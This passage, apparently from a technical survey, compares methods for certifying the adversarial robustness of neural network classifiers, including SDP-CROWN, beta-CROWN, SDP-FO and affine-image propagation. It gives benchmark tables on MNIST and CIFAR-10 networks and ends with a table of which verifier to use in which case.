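Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on 200 images each, using one V100 GPU. The radius was 1.0 for the MNIST MLP and 0.3 for the other two MNIST networks. It was 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge and 24/255 for the rest. The "norm product" column shows the accuracy certified by the crude Lipschitz bound from the previous section.

| Network | Neurons | PGD | Norm product | α-CROWN | Beta-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
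|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 994 | 54 | 29 | 1.5 | 36 | 32.5 (2.5 s) |
| ConvSmall, MNIST | 5,598 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0 | 16 | 81.5 (12 s) |
| ConvLarge, MNIST | 48,858 | 84 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 79.5 (88 s) |
| CNN-A, CIFAR-10 | 9,326 | 55.5 | 39 | 7.5 | 20 | 49 (12 s) |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 15,876 | 59.5 | 33 | 0 | 3 | 49.5 (16 s) |
| CNN-C, CIFAR-10 | 5,650 | 47 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 42.5 (10 s) |
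| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | 7,934 | 52.5 | 33 | 6 | 17.5 | 43.5 (9 s) |
| ConvDeep, CIFAR-10 | 9,838 | 50.5 | 39.5 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 46 (25 s) |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 65,546 | 72.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 63.5 (73 s) |

On the largest network, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of images in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN certified 2.5% in 47 seconds each. Splitting hardly helped, since β-CROWN certified only 5% and took an average of 289 seconds per image. The norm product certified more images than α-CROWN or β-CROWN and took about a second.

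The norm product did so well because Chiu and colleagues had retrained every network to have a Lipschitz constant near 1. They trained each network normally, then trained a new one to imitate its outputs while penalising its spectral norms. The retrained networks are not verification-agnostic, and they are less accurate. The MNIST MLP classifies only 79% of clean images correctly, and CNN-A only 62%. CNN-A and CNN-B have essentially the same layers as the networks of Dathathri and colleagues but different weights, so these results can't be compared with the 2020 results.

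Chiu and Zhang's factorised SDP solver could handle only the smallest network, the MLP, where it certified 53% of images at 0.3 hours each. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% at 2.5 seconds each. PGD gave an upper bound of 54% on robust accuracy, so a full SDP appeared to settle almost every image.

The 53% may be too high. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, report a PGD accuracy of only 50.5% on this network with the same radius and settings, and certified accuracy can't exceed PGD accuracy on the same images. Both papers give identical figures for α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and the norm product, which suggests that they used the same images. If so, at least five of the factorised solver's certificates are wrong, possibly because of the trace limit that its eigenvalue repair assumes. Neither paper discusses the discrepancy,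 so the solver's certificates are worth rechecking before relying on them.

### Keeping the shape of the ball

SDP-CROWN gives looser bounds on ordinary networks because a weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN then encloses in a larger ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid before the next layer. For example, it encloses an ellipse with half-widths 1 and 0.1, tilted by 45 degrees, in a circle of radius 1, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. Training the network to have small spectral norms keeps this looseness low.

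The 2026 method keeps the tilted ellipsoid as an extra constraint and also lets the verifier choose the slopes g freely. The exact version would require a large matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, as in SDP-FO. Chiu and colleagues avoid computing eigenvalues by using Gershgorin's theorem, the very loose check described earlier for SDP-FO. The check is less loose here because the verifier first rescales the rows and columns with weights that it optimises, and because the large entries in convolutional layers tend to lie near the diagonal.

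The new tests include five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. Two of them, CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv-4, come from Dathathri and colleagues and have norm products of 632 and 446, which are far too large for a Lipschitz certificate.

| Network and radius | PGD | Beta-CROWN | SDP-CROWN, 2025 | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 98 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 (27 s) |
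| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 75.5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 (40 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 (49 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv-4, 32/255 | 53 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 (43 s) |

On CNN-A-Adv, the 2025 version of SDP-CROWN certified fewer images than Beta-CROWN, which confirms that its earlier success depended on how the networks were trained. The affine-image version with splitting certified more than five times as many. It also did better on the retrained networks, reaching 70.5% in 14 seconds on the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge and 49.5% in 8 seconds on the MLP, the one case where a full SDP solver had seemed clearly better.

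These comparisons omit SDP-FO, although it can handle both Euclidean balls and a network the size of CNN-A. On CNN-A-Adv, 14.5 percentage points are still undecided, so a full SDP could improve the result. This may be the most promising use left for SDP-FO on image classifiers, but it remains untested. All five networks without regularisation have under 10,000 neurons, so the results don't show how the new method would perform on an ordinary network with 65,000.

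### Properties other than classification

Unlike SDP-FO, bound propagation has to enclose a quadratic property, such as the autoencoder's squared error, between straight lines. The lines get closer to the curve as the range of the output shrinks, so splitting can compensate for the gap. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply bound propagation with splitting to general optimisation problems with products, quotients and trigonometric terms. Their solver finished 421 of 505 benchmark problems within 180 seconds each, more than any of six established global solvers. They didn't test SDP verifiers, and they expect the method to help most when there are few variables.

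The autoencoder's decoder probably has only eight inputs, so splitting its input box might also work well, but none of these studies tried it. For a quadratic property with hundreds of inputs, SDP-FO is still a reasonable first choice.

Bound propagation has the stronger record on controllers, which also tend to have few inputs. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues proved stability properties of neural controllers for simulated quadrotors over large regions of the state space. The hardest proof took 29 hours and split the region into about 1.5 billion pieces. Without clipping, the same verifier failed to prove it within three days. They also verified 61% of the instances for a small vision transformer, whose softmax layers have no exact quadratic encoding.

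Software support also favors bound propagation. The α,β-CROWN verifier includes clipping and won the field's annual competition in 2025, while the repository with SDP-FO's code has been read-only since 2024.

### Which method to use

The times below are rough guides based on the experiments above. They are per image, or per query if the property has no wrong classes. "Splitting" means α,β-CROWN with cuts and clipping.

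| Network | Perturbation | Property | Time allowed | Start with | When to add an SDP solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 activations | Per pixel | Linear | Minutes | Splitting | On undecided images, especially after normal training: factorised or interior-point solver |
| 5,000 to 20,000 activations | Per pixel | Linear | Seconds to minutes | Splitting | No published case for it |
| Up to 2,000 activations | Euclidean | Linear | Seconds, or up to half an hour with an SDP | Affine-image SDP-CROWN with splitting | On undecided images: factorised solver, with certificates rechecked |
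| 5,000 to 20,000 activations | Euclidean | Linear | A minute, or hours with an SDP | Affine-image SDP-CROWN with splitting | For a few important queries: SDP-FO, untested |
| About 50,000 or more, small Lipschitz constant | Euclidean | Linear | Up to a minute or two | Norm product, then affine-image SDP-CROWN | Too slow |
| Small Lipschitz constant, very many images | Euclidean | Linear | Milliseconds | One Lipschitz bound per pair of classes | Once per network, to tighten those bounds |
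| Up to 20,000 activations, many inputs | Box or Euclidean | Quadratic | Hours | SDP-FO | Already the first choice |
| Few inputs, such as a controller | Box | Linear or nonlinear | Minutes to days | Bound propagation that splits the input box | For quadratic properties, as a comparison |
| Smooth activations or attention | Per pixel | Linear | Seconds to minutes | Splitting, without a guarantee of completeness | Only with looser encodings of the activations |
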